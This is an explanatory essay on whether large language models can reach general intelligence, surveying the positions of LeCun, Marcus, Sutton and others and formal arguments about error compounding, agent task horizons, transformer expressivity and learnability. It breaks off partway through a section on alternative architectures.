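# What would overturn the claim that large language models cannot reach general intelligence

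## What is claimed when people say language models cannot reach general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of a text. LLMs power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and several of the companies that build them expect to reach AGI by developing them further. Some well-known researchers think this cannot work. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, told an audience in April 2026 that the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence is "complete BS".

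People who say that large language models cannot reach general intelligence may mean that current systems lack it, that systems of this kind can never have it, or that it is a long way off. These claims are different, so evidence for one may not support another.

### How a language model works

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun explains why this works so well for language: nobody can predict exactly which word comes next, but the number of possible words is finite, so a network can give each one a probability. The software then picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text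 and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Most LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its attention mechanism lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, often hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, which are set during pretraining. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens of existing text and, at each position, computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.08 for a probability of 0.92 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

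Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens that led to good scores. The graders were mostly people at first, but increasingly they are programs that run the code or check the proof. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding to reinforcement learning with these automatic graders. "Next-token prediction" still correctly describes how such a model produces its output, but not everything that training rewarded, since a sequence that scores well becomes more probable whether or not any person would have written it. The article adds that most of what these models contain still comes from pretraining on human text.

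The developer freezes the weights when training ends, so conversations with users do not change them. Within a conversation, the model works from those weights and from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. If a user explains the rules of an invented game, the model can then play it. Once the explanation drops out of the window, the model loses the rules unless another program has saved them.

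Two techniques extend this basic scheme. With a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate text and takes it as input before answering, so a hard question gets more computation than an easy one. A harness is a program around the model that gives it tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (Infobae, 2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door, while the harness outside runs the errands and decides which information goes back in. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness for its programming assistant, Claude Code, which had more than 500,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files. Researchers at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and UCL in London estimated that 98.4% of it is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

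### What would count as general intelligence

There is no agreed test for AGI, and the choice of definition can settle the argument before any system is tested. One family of definitions is about flexibility. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence by an agent's performance across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience, regardless of the skills it already has. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) combines the two by defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information.

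The other family of definitions concerns output. Under an economic definition, a system is an AGI if it can do a large share of the work people are paid for. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this changes the meaning of the term, which originally referred to robust competence in novel situations.

Suppose a company builds an LLM that, after heavy training on each occupation, does the computer work of accountants, programmers and lawyers as well as professionals do. When a new occupation appears, the company needs six months and a great deal of data to add it. This system is plausibly an AGI under the economic definition but not under Chollet's, because a person would learn the new job from far less experience. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether LLMs had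 reached general intelligence.

People use different definitions of AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has declared AGI achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, means an AI that can do almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer. LeCun's standard includes the physical world, so Brockman's forecast could come true in full without meeting it. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun says that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can and that no car drives itself in all conditions, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. He also prefers the term "human-level AI" to "general" intelligence, because he considers human intelligence highly specialised.

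"Architecture" has two meanings in this debate. A network architecture, such as the transformer, is the wiring of a neural network. A cognitive architecture is the set of fixed parts of a mind or AI system, such as its memories, learning rules and control, and how they work together. Soar, a classic example from the 1980s, has a working memory, a long-term store of if-then rules and a mechanism that turns solved problems into new rules. An LLM seems to have few such parts. Its weights act as a long-term memory that only the developer can write to, its context window acts as a short-term memory, and its learning rule is switched off during use. A harness adds parts without changing the transformer. A researcher who calls for "a new architecture" may therefore be asking for a different network, or for different parts around the same one.

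### Three claims and how they connect

The present-gap claim is that today's LLM-based systems fall short of AGI. It is about particular machines at a particular date, and tests can support or undermine it. In 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, a Taiwanese report of an interview, one example LeCun gives is the question of whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many LLMs recommended walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to get there too, but failures like this can disappear with the next model.

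The much stronger, in-principle claim is that no system built on next-token prediction can reach AGI, however large or well trained. Defending it requires an argument about that kind of system, because a list of current mistakes is not enough. In the same interview, LeCun names two defects that he thinks no patch can repair: an LLM has no internal simulator to predict the consequences of an action, and it does not plan by searching through possible actions. He grants that a chain of thought helps, but thinks it selects the text that sounds most like a good plan, without predicting how carrying out the plan would change the world. Whether current models work this way internally is an empirical question. If they do not, the argument has a false premise, even if the models still fall short of AGI.

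The timing claim is that AGI will not arrive within a stated number of years. It covers every design, including those nobody has published yet. A timing claim without a number, such as "AGI is far off", is hard to refute and of little use to a forecaster.

These claims fail under different conditions. In the table, each event happens within the period that the timing claim covers.

| Event | Present-gap claim | In-principle claim | Timing claim |
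|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM reaches AGI | no longer true | false | false |
| A different design reaches AGI | still true of LLMs | untouched | false |
| An LLM with added parts reaches AGI | no longer true | disputed | false |
| No system reaches AGI | still true | neither proved nor refuted | true |

If a system with a different design reached general intelligence, the in-principle claim about LLMs would still hold, and many who make it would be pleased. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build a different kind of model, one that predicts how actions will change the world. If AMI Labs reached AGI in three years, LeCun could fairly say he had been right about LLMs, but anyone who had relied on him to conclude that AGI was decades away would have been badly wrong.

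The step from "LLMs cannot do it" to "it will not happen soon" therefore needs an extra premise, namely that no other design will succeed in the period either. In terms of probability, let L be the event that an LLM reaches AGI by some year, and D the event that a different design does. Then

P(AGI by that year) = P(L) + P(D and not L)

The in-principle claim sets P(L) to zero but implies nothing about D. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to L and 10% to D without L, for a total of 25%. If she then becomes certain that L will not happen, D accounts for 10 of the remaining 85 percentage points, and her probability of AGI falls to about 12%. The size of the drop depends on how much of her estimate rested on LLMs. Years without AGI cannot prove the in-principle claim, because an LLM might need longer.

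An LLM with added parts is the hardest case to classify and the most realistic, because companies already sell LLMs inside harnesses. Critics draw the boundary in different places. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, counts an LLM wrapped in ordinary program code as neurosymbolic AI, a combination of neural networks with explicit rules. He has recommended such hybrids for years, so he would count their success in his favour. LeCun, in the interview that 鉅亨網 reported, treats document retrieval, tools and self-checking loops as attachments that leave the model's way of learning unchanged. Yet in his conversation with Manyika, he describes systems that generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to choose among them as "no longer pure LLMs". His own proposal also keeps an LLM as the language interface of a larger system, with planning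 done elsewhere. Unless critics state in advance which additions are allowed, they can defend the in-principle claim against almost any result by saying that the successful system is not an LLM.

### Who claims what

LeCun makes all three claims. He told WIRED that LLMs will become more useful, but "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", as reported in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. At Brown, he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they are "on a good path" to human intelligence, without having reached it. He has no doubt that machines will eventually reach it.

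Marcus makes the present-gap claim firmly, and a qualified version of the in-principle claim that applies to LLMs on their own. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he repeats his earlier verdict that LLMs are no "direct route" to a beneficial, transformative AGI, while allowing that neural networks which work better with symbols may thrive. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he called AGI from the leading companies increasingly unlikely, "at least in the near term", because they were all following the same recipe of scaling. His later account weakens that reason, since in the November 2026 interview that Infobae discusses, he accuses the companies of having quietly used hybrid methods since late 2023.

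Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that LLMs are a poor starting point because they learn to imitate what people write, without a goal of their own and without finding out from the world whether their expectations were right. His position is close to the in-principle claim, although he offers no proof of impossibility and his view does not imply that AGI is distant. Supporters of scaling nevertheless cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argued that general methods backed by more computation usually beat building in human ideas.

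Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that LLMs can scale to AGI, mainly because they do not keep learning in an open-ended way after training. This does not reassure him about timing. In his 2025 essays *Foom & Doom*, he expected AGI to come from a design not yet invented, and warned that such a design might go from unimpressive to superhuman with little notice. Of the four, he most sharply separates the question of whether LLMs can reach AGI in principle from the question of when AGI will arrive.

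People who expect LLMs to suffice usually talk about continued progress, and seldom about LLMs in their present form. In 2026 Brockman described himself as "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reaffirmed in February 2026 his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and length of training. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less committed. He thinks existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation", and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. If those ideas turned out to be additions to an LLM, his forecast would belong in the disputed row of the table. Brockman and Amodei sell the systems they are forecasting, and LeCun sells the rival approach, so none of these estimates comes from a disinterested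 party.

### How "not by scaling alone" becomes "never"

Press reports often turn a qualified statement into an absolute one. Before he left Meta, LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ...". Because of the word "just", someone who agrees with him may still expect an LLM with a new training method or a better memory to succeed. The listing for a podcast episode, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (December 2025), is headed "Why LLMs Will Never Get Us to AGI", but the remark it quotes is about a particular plan, which is to "just train up the LLMs" with more synthetic data, more hired instructors and new tweaks to reinforcement learning. LeCun says this plan is never going to work. The plan covers much more than scaling, but it doesn't include changes to the design of LLMs.

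LeCun's best-known calculation has undergone a similar change. In IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, a typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes, or nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, or roughly 115 terabytes in total. A small child has therefore taken in as much raw data through sight alone as the largest models take in from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The report goes further and rejects the belief that larger text collections and larger language models will lead to AGI. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* (2026) presents the same calculation after an opening sentence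 that calls LLMs a dead end and says AGI is years away.

The calculation supports neither extension. It compares quantities of raw data, and much of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment before, so equal byte counts do not mean equal amounts to learn. Even if they did, the calculation covers only text, and developers now also train models on images and audio, which they split into tokens as they do text. LeCun objects to that practice on separate grounds, arguing that no one can compute a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames of a video. Unlike the byte count, that objection is relevant to the in-principle claim. The calculation also contains nothing about dates.

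The absolute headline misstates LeCun's particular argument but is closer to his broader view, since he has said elsewhere, without qualification, that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence. It would distort Marcus's view more. In his 2025 article, Marcus declares that pure scaling has failed, but he ends by allowing that "scaling may be part of the solution" alongside new ideas. He took care not to claim that LLMs can never contribute to AGI.

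## Do mathematical results set a ceiling on next-token prediction?

Critics have offered several formal arguments that large language models cannot reach general intelligence even in principle. These arguments concern how errors accumulate, what a transformer can compute, and what any system can learn from data. Each rests on assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about whether real systems satisfy them.

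### Do errors accumulate until long answers fail?

LeCun's best-known formal argument fits on one slide. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, drew all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer out of the correct part. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

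P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If one token in a thousand is fatal (e = 0.001), an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time. An answer of 10,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, is correct 0.005% of the time.

Now suppose the system catches and repairs 99% of its errors before they spoil the answer. The rate of lasting errors falls to 0.00001 per token, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about 90% of the time. Success doesn't drop to 37% until 100,000 tokens, a hundred times the length at which it did without repairs. But with a fixed repair rate, success still falls exponentially toward zero as answers get longer.

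Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the formula assumes e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption" but still concludes that the drift is exponential. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that by September 2025 his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors" above the same conclusion.

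The definition of e assumes that errors are irreparable. A token leaves the correct part of the tree only if no continuation can still produce a correct answer, and how often that happens depends on what counts as a correct answer. If every line of a calculation must be right, one wrong digit makes the answer incorrect. But when only the result matters, the model can write a wrong digit and then correct it without ever leaving the correct part of the tree.

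Miranda proposes an alternative model in which a system that goes off track has some chance of recovering at each step. If the chance of going off track is 0.001 per step and the chance of recovering is 0.01, the system's chance of being on track levels off at about 91% as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests fitting both models to the success rates of systems that have an automatic checker, but reports no results.

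Tokens may also differ in how much depends on them. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens complete a phrase or restate settled content, while a small number k of key tokens carry the decisions. They replace LeCun's formula with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the error rate of ordinary tokens, e_non, is close to zero. An answer with 50 decisions at a 1% risk each would succeed about 60% of the time, whether it ran to 1,000 tokens or 10,000.

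This helps only if k grows more slowly than the text's length, n. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key tokens. If that share is constant, k grows in proportion to n and the decline is still exponential, though about eleven times slower. They hypothesize that k grows more slowly than this, and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

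Experiments show that real errors are neither constant nor independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with integers. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without a chain of thought, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

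The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models made more errors when the record contained more errors, and larger models were no less susceptible. LeCun's formula therefore overestimated the accuracy of these models. Models that wrote a chain of thought were not affected by errors in the record, and they could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

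Sinha and colleagues also point out that, under LeCun's own assumptions, a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a system completes. A system with step accuracy p has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without error, so raising p from 99% to 99.9% lengthens that run from 69 steps to 693. The same gain can look negligible on a benchmark of short questions.

### Task horizons and the error rate

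METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, has data on more realistic work. Its researchers time people on tasks, then estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which they call the agent's 50% time horizon. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. It is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also fixes the ratio between an agent's horizons at different levels of reliability. The 80% horizon, the length of task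 that the agent completes 80% of the time, must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | any | about a third as long | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The Opus 4.5 figures are METR's estimates from December 2025, about a month after the model came out. They are imprecise, with a 95% interval for the 50% horizon that ran from under two hours to over twenty. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. All these ratios are below the constant-hazard value, so agents fail on short tasks more often than you would expect from their record on long ones.

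One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which gives a success rate of exp(−(t/λ)ᶜ) on tasks of length t. The risk of failure is constant if c is 1 and declines during the task if c is below 1. The estimates of c clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for people. A value of 0.6 implies that the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. Ord warned that the data provide little evidence about very high reliability. The Weibull curve and METR's own type of curve fit about equally well, but the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long.

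*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that such a curve cannot establish a falling hazard, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard within every task, with a half-life of four hours on the half of tasks that are easy for it and 30 minutes on the half that are hard. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about 72 minutes and its 80% horizon about 18.5 minutes, a ratio of 0.26, which is almost exactly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The hazard seems to fall because successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy group.

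Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. In METR's records of such attempts, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard declines within a task. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the evidence suggested a rising hazard, but in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao's work is a single-author preprint, AI assistants derived much of its mathematics, and its assumptions cannot be checked against the data.

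METR's data therefore leave open whether errors compound within a task, but they are clearer evidence of how large the error rate is. The 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days and the 80% horizon about every 204 days. If the hazard is constant, the error rate halves each time the horizon doubles. Developers kept reducing LeCun's e while their models still produced one token at a time, so e is not a fixed property of next-token prediction. The rate can also be very low. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens on a task that it completes half the time, the formula implies about seven fatal errors per million tokens.

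These figures may overstate what the agents can do, because a program can score every task in METR's suite and an agent can often find its own mistakes by running its code. METR's researchers noticed that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information themselves.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

In the same Harvard lecture, LeCun objected that LLMs perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. This is true of a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once, however hard the question is.

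William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that every problem a fixed-size transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, provided the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length.

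Some problems that a child could solve with a pencil probably lie outside TC⁰. One is working out where five cups end up after a list of moves that rearrange them, which only requires updating their positions after each move. If TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe, no fixed transformer can solve this problem in one pass for lists of every length. A sufficiently large transformer could still handle lists of up to, say, a thousand moves.

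A chain of thought gives the model the pencil. It can record the positions after each move, and every token it writes adds another pass through the layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much this helps, using a slightly generalised transformer:

- If the number of intermediate tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little.
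- If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can recognise every regular language, the class of problems that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve. The cup problem is one of them.
- If it grows polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of a tractable problem.

These theorems show that intermediate text changes what a model can compute. This holds even though the text is, as the critic Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute accurately says in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, "just next‑token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought". Whether trained models use the text well is an empirical question. The survey that prompted the article offers evidence by collecting reasoning failures in existing models. Peiyang Song, who co-wrote the survey, concludes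 that scaling alone is unlikely to remove them all, but also counts LLMs as part of the route to AGI.

In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Eran Malach argued that even very simple next-token predictors can carry out general computation with a chain of thought, and that much of the power of language models comes from the chain of thought. A weakness of his construction is that it could use a different predictor at each step, while an LLM uses the same weights throughout.

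In *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) studied a next-token predictor made of one artificial neuron. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the preceding values and applies a simple function, such as a threshold. The result becomes the next token, and the same neuron runs again. They proved that, after a fixed re-encoding of the input, such a neuron can reproduce any circuit of s gates in a number of steps proportional to s². A circuit of 1,000 gates would therefore take on the order of a million steps.

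The difficulty is that the same weights are applied to different values each time the sequence grows by one token. Magen and colleagues solved this by placing the weights at positions taken from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. This spacing keeps the weights for one gate from interfering with those for another. A single neuron can therefore simulate any computation that finishes in polynomial time.

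Dale Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini tested Google's commercial model Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). They reduced a universal computer, one that can run any program, to 2,027 rules for rewriting text, and found a prompt with which the model applied every rule correctly. The model reads a small window that moves along the text and adds new symbols at the end, so the text serves as unlimited memory. In real systems that memory is finite, as it is in ordinary computers.

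If human thought is computable, these results rule out the argument that LLMs cannot, even in principle, reach general intelligence because they produce one token at a time. The results are not evidence that LLMs will reach it, since many simple systems, such as Conway's Game of Life, are also universal, and nobody expects those to become intelligent.

### Why expressing a computation is different from learning it

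A universality theorem states that suitable weights exist. Training has to find them, from the data available and in a reasonable time.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, illustrates the gap. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) explains that Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every program that could have generated the sequence so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose that a computable process μ generates the data. The predictor M assigns every sequence x a probability of at least c × μ(x), where c is a positive constant that depends only on μ. Its total excess loss, compared with a predictor that already knows μ, therefore never exceeds log₂(1/c) bits, even over an endless sequence. Predicting the next symbol is thus a demanding enough objective to reward discovering any computable pattern. But no program can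 compute M, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually produce the observed sequence and which will run forever without doing so.

What an efficient algorithm can learn depends heavily on its training data. Magen and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm can learn their threshold neuron from examples that include the complete chain of thought. Learning from final answers alone is intractable in general if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. Human text contains some worked solutions, but people leave out many of their reasoning steps. An LLM may therefore be able to express a form of reasoning that it cannot learn efficiently from its training text.

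*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, describes a small, clear case of a learning failure. The task uses a star-shaped map with several arms leading out from a centre. The model receives the connections in random order, together with the centre and the tip of one arm, and has to write the path between them. The hard part is choosing the correct arm, and the simplest way to do that is to trace the path back from the tip. After that, the model only has to follow the connections.

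In standard training, the model predicts each token with all the correct earlier tokens in view, a method called teacher forcing. After the first choice, it can therefore find each node by looking up the neighbour of the one before. It quickly learns this shortcut and gets most of the tokens right. Only the first choice still requires looking ahead, and in the experiments that was not enough for the models to learn to do it. When the trained models had to write the whole path themselves, they picked an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time.

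This failure differs from LeCun's accumulation of small errors, because the decisive mistake comes at the first step and the later steps are easy. Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, failed in the same way, so the transformer's design was not responsible. The transformer learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the path to start from the tip. In several settings it also succeeded when they hid the earlier correct tokens and made it predict the whole path from the question. The model could therefore express the solution, but the usual form of training did not produce it.

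It is unclear how often something similar happens in ordinary text. Reinforcement learning on completed answers avoids the shortcut because the model has to work from its own earlier tokens. But the model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward, and random guesses rarely solve a problem with many hard choices.

### Is it intractable to learn human-like behaviour?

The broadest of the formal arguments applies to machine learning in general. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and has perfect data, consisting of situations paired with what a person might do in each. The engineer wants a program of limited size that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that no method can reliably find such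 a program in a feasible amount of time.

The proof proceeds by contradiction:

1. Assume that an efficient method exists. Given examples from any distribution that some small program can match, it finds a program that does better than chance.
2. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It asks whether some small program predicts a given source of data perfectly, or whether every small program does barely better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara's work of 2022 implies that this problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient solution would yield efficient solutions to a huge family of problems that appear to have none.
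3. Apply the learning method to examples from that source and test the resulting program on new examples. If it beats chance, the source must be of the perfectly predictable kind.
4. The method has now solved an NP-hard problem efficiently. Almost all computer scientists believe this to be impossible, so no such method exists.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects to the proof's step from human behaviour to arbitrary data. The contradiction arises only if the method also works on the artificial sources in step 2, which can be as hard to learn as the proof requires. An engineer who wants human-like AI needs only a method that works on human behaviour. The proof gives no reason to think that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest source a mathematician can construct.

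Guerzhoy thinks the proof would be difficult to repair. It would need a precise definition of "human-like", so that the theorem could use the actual structure of human behaviour. It would also have to account for the inductive biases of particular learning systems, meaning the patterns they learn more easily than others. A method can fail on most conceivable data and still do well on the data people produce.

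Guerzhoy's objection succeeds against the proof as it stands. LLMs already predict human text far better than chance, which is the sort of success the theorem was supposed to rule out. That success does not strictly contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, and a finite system cannot refute a claim about growth. But it makes it less plausible that human behaviour is among the hardest cases. The proof's failure leaves open whether human-level AI is feasible to learn.

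### Which limits would a replacement inherit?

The intractability proof does not mention transformers, tokens or text. If van Rooij and colleagues were right, their conclusion would also apply to LeCun's proposed systems and to any other design that learns human-like behaviour from data, so a critic could not consistently use it against LLMs while recommending another such system.

Error accumulation is just as general, because any system that acts in steps can make a mistake at each one. LeCun proposes to plan by applying a world model repeatedly, with each predicted state becoming the input for the next prediction, so an error in an early state can distort all the later ones. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his remedy is to start acting and replan along the way. An LLM agent does something similar when it runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. A replacement for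 LLMs might make fewer mistakes or notice them sooner, but the formula does not establish that it would. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a ceiling on the reliability of a whole output that holds for any model, and treats the further loss from building on a model's own faulty tokens as a separate problem.

The limit on a single pass also applies partly to other designs. A network that does a fixed amount of parallel work before answering faces similar restrictions, whether it predicts words or the next state of a robot arm. Designs avoid these restrictions by repeating their computation, as an LLM does with a chain of thought and LeCun's planner would do by searching through possible actions. Some critics also argue that limited serial depth prevents lasting learning, which is a separate claim about what happens after deployment.

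If one-way functions exist, cryptographers can construct functions that look random to every efficient learner, and no architecture could learn them from input-output examples. People could not learn them either, so we can infer little from them about what general intelligence requires.

The path-finding failure is the easiest to avoid. A design with a different training objective might never learn the shortcut, but developers can also change an LLM's objective and still have it write one token at a time. The most promising remaining argument for the in-principle claim is that no feasible training on the available data would lead a next-token predictor to general intelligence, even though suitable weights exist. None of these theorems proves or rules out such a limit on training.

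## When does a changed language model count as a new architecture?

The in-principle claim covers every system built on next-token prediction, but companies keep changing such systems, and critics disagree about which changes take a system outside the claim. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, argued that incrementally improving LLMs is not a viable route to human-level AGI with realistic amounts of computing power. He also specified in advance what he would count as an LLM. His definition includes LLMs that use tools, such as the mathematics engine Wolfram Alpha, as long as the LLM coordinates the tools and deals with the user. It excludes LLMs with radically new parts or a very different learning algorithm, and systems in which the LLM is only one of many components. Goertzel conceded that borderline cases could make the category meaningless,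 but saw none at the time.

Claude Code, in which the model requests each action, falls inside Goertzel's definition. Marcus (2026) does not count Claude Code as a "pure LLM", because it has 53 symbolic tools and a large amount of symbolic code around the model, and he concluded that its success is no victory for pure LLMs. Both are sceptics about LLMs, but if a descendant of Claude Code reached AGI, Goertzel's claim would be false, while Marcus would say that events had proved him right.

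Some critics, such as Sublime (2024) in *The AI Race*, argue that deep neural networks in general are a poor basis for AGI, which would also rule out most of the proposed replacements for LLMs. Sublime counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a deep-learning system. But AlphaGo chose its moves with a tree search as well as a neural network, so supporters of hybrid AI count it as a hybrid.

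### Five places where a design can change

Designers can change an LLM-based system in five places:

- the training objective, which is the quantity that training tries to raise or lower
- the network, such as the transformer
- learning after deployment, meaning whether use changes the weights
- memory, meaning what the system can store and find again
- the surrounding program, or harness

Saving a note in a file adds to a model's memory but is not learning in this sense, because the model reads the note with the same weights as before.

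| System | Training objective | Network | Learning after deployment | Memory | Surrounding program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | next token, then reward | transformer | none | context window | simple |
| Coding agent with files and tools | same as the model inside it | transformer | none | context window and files | extensive |
| State-space and attention hybrid | next token | running summaries with some attention | none | context window, partly compressed | simple |
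| Diffusion language model | restore hidden tokens | usually a transformer that looks both ways | none | context window | repeated passes over the whole text |
| AlphaProof | text, then reward for checked proofs | transformer | yes, on variants of a hard problem | context window and a tree of partial proofs | search and a proof checker |

Reasoning models differ from older LLMs mainly in their training objective. That difference alone matters to a critic whose claim is about systems trained only to imitate text, because hardly any leading model is now trained that way.

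State-space hybrids change the network. A state-space layer, the kind used in Mamba, keeps a summary h of fixed size and updates it with each token x:

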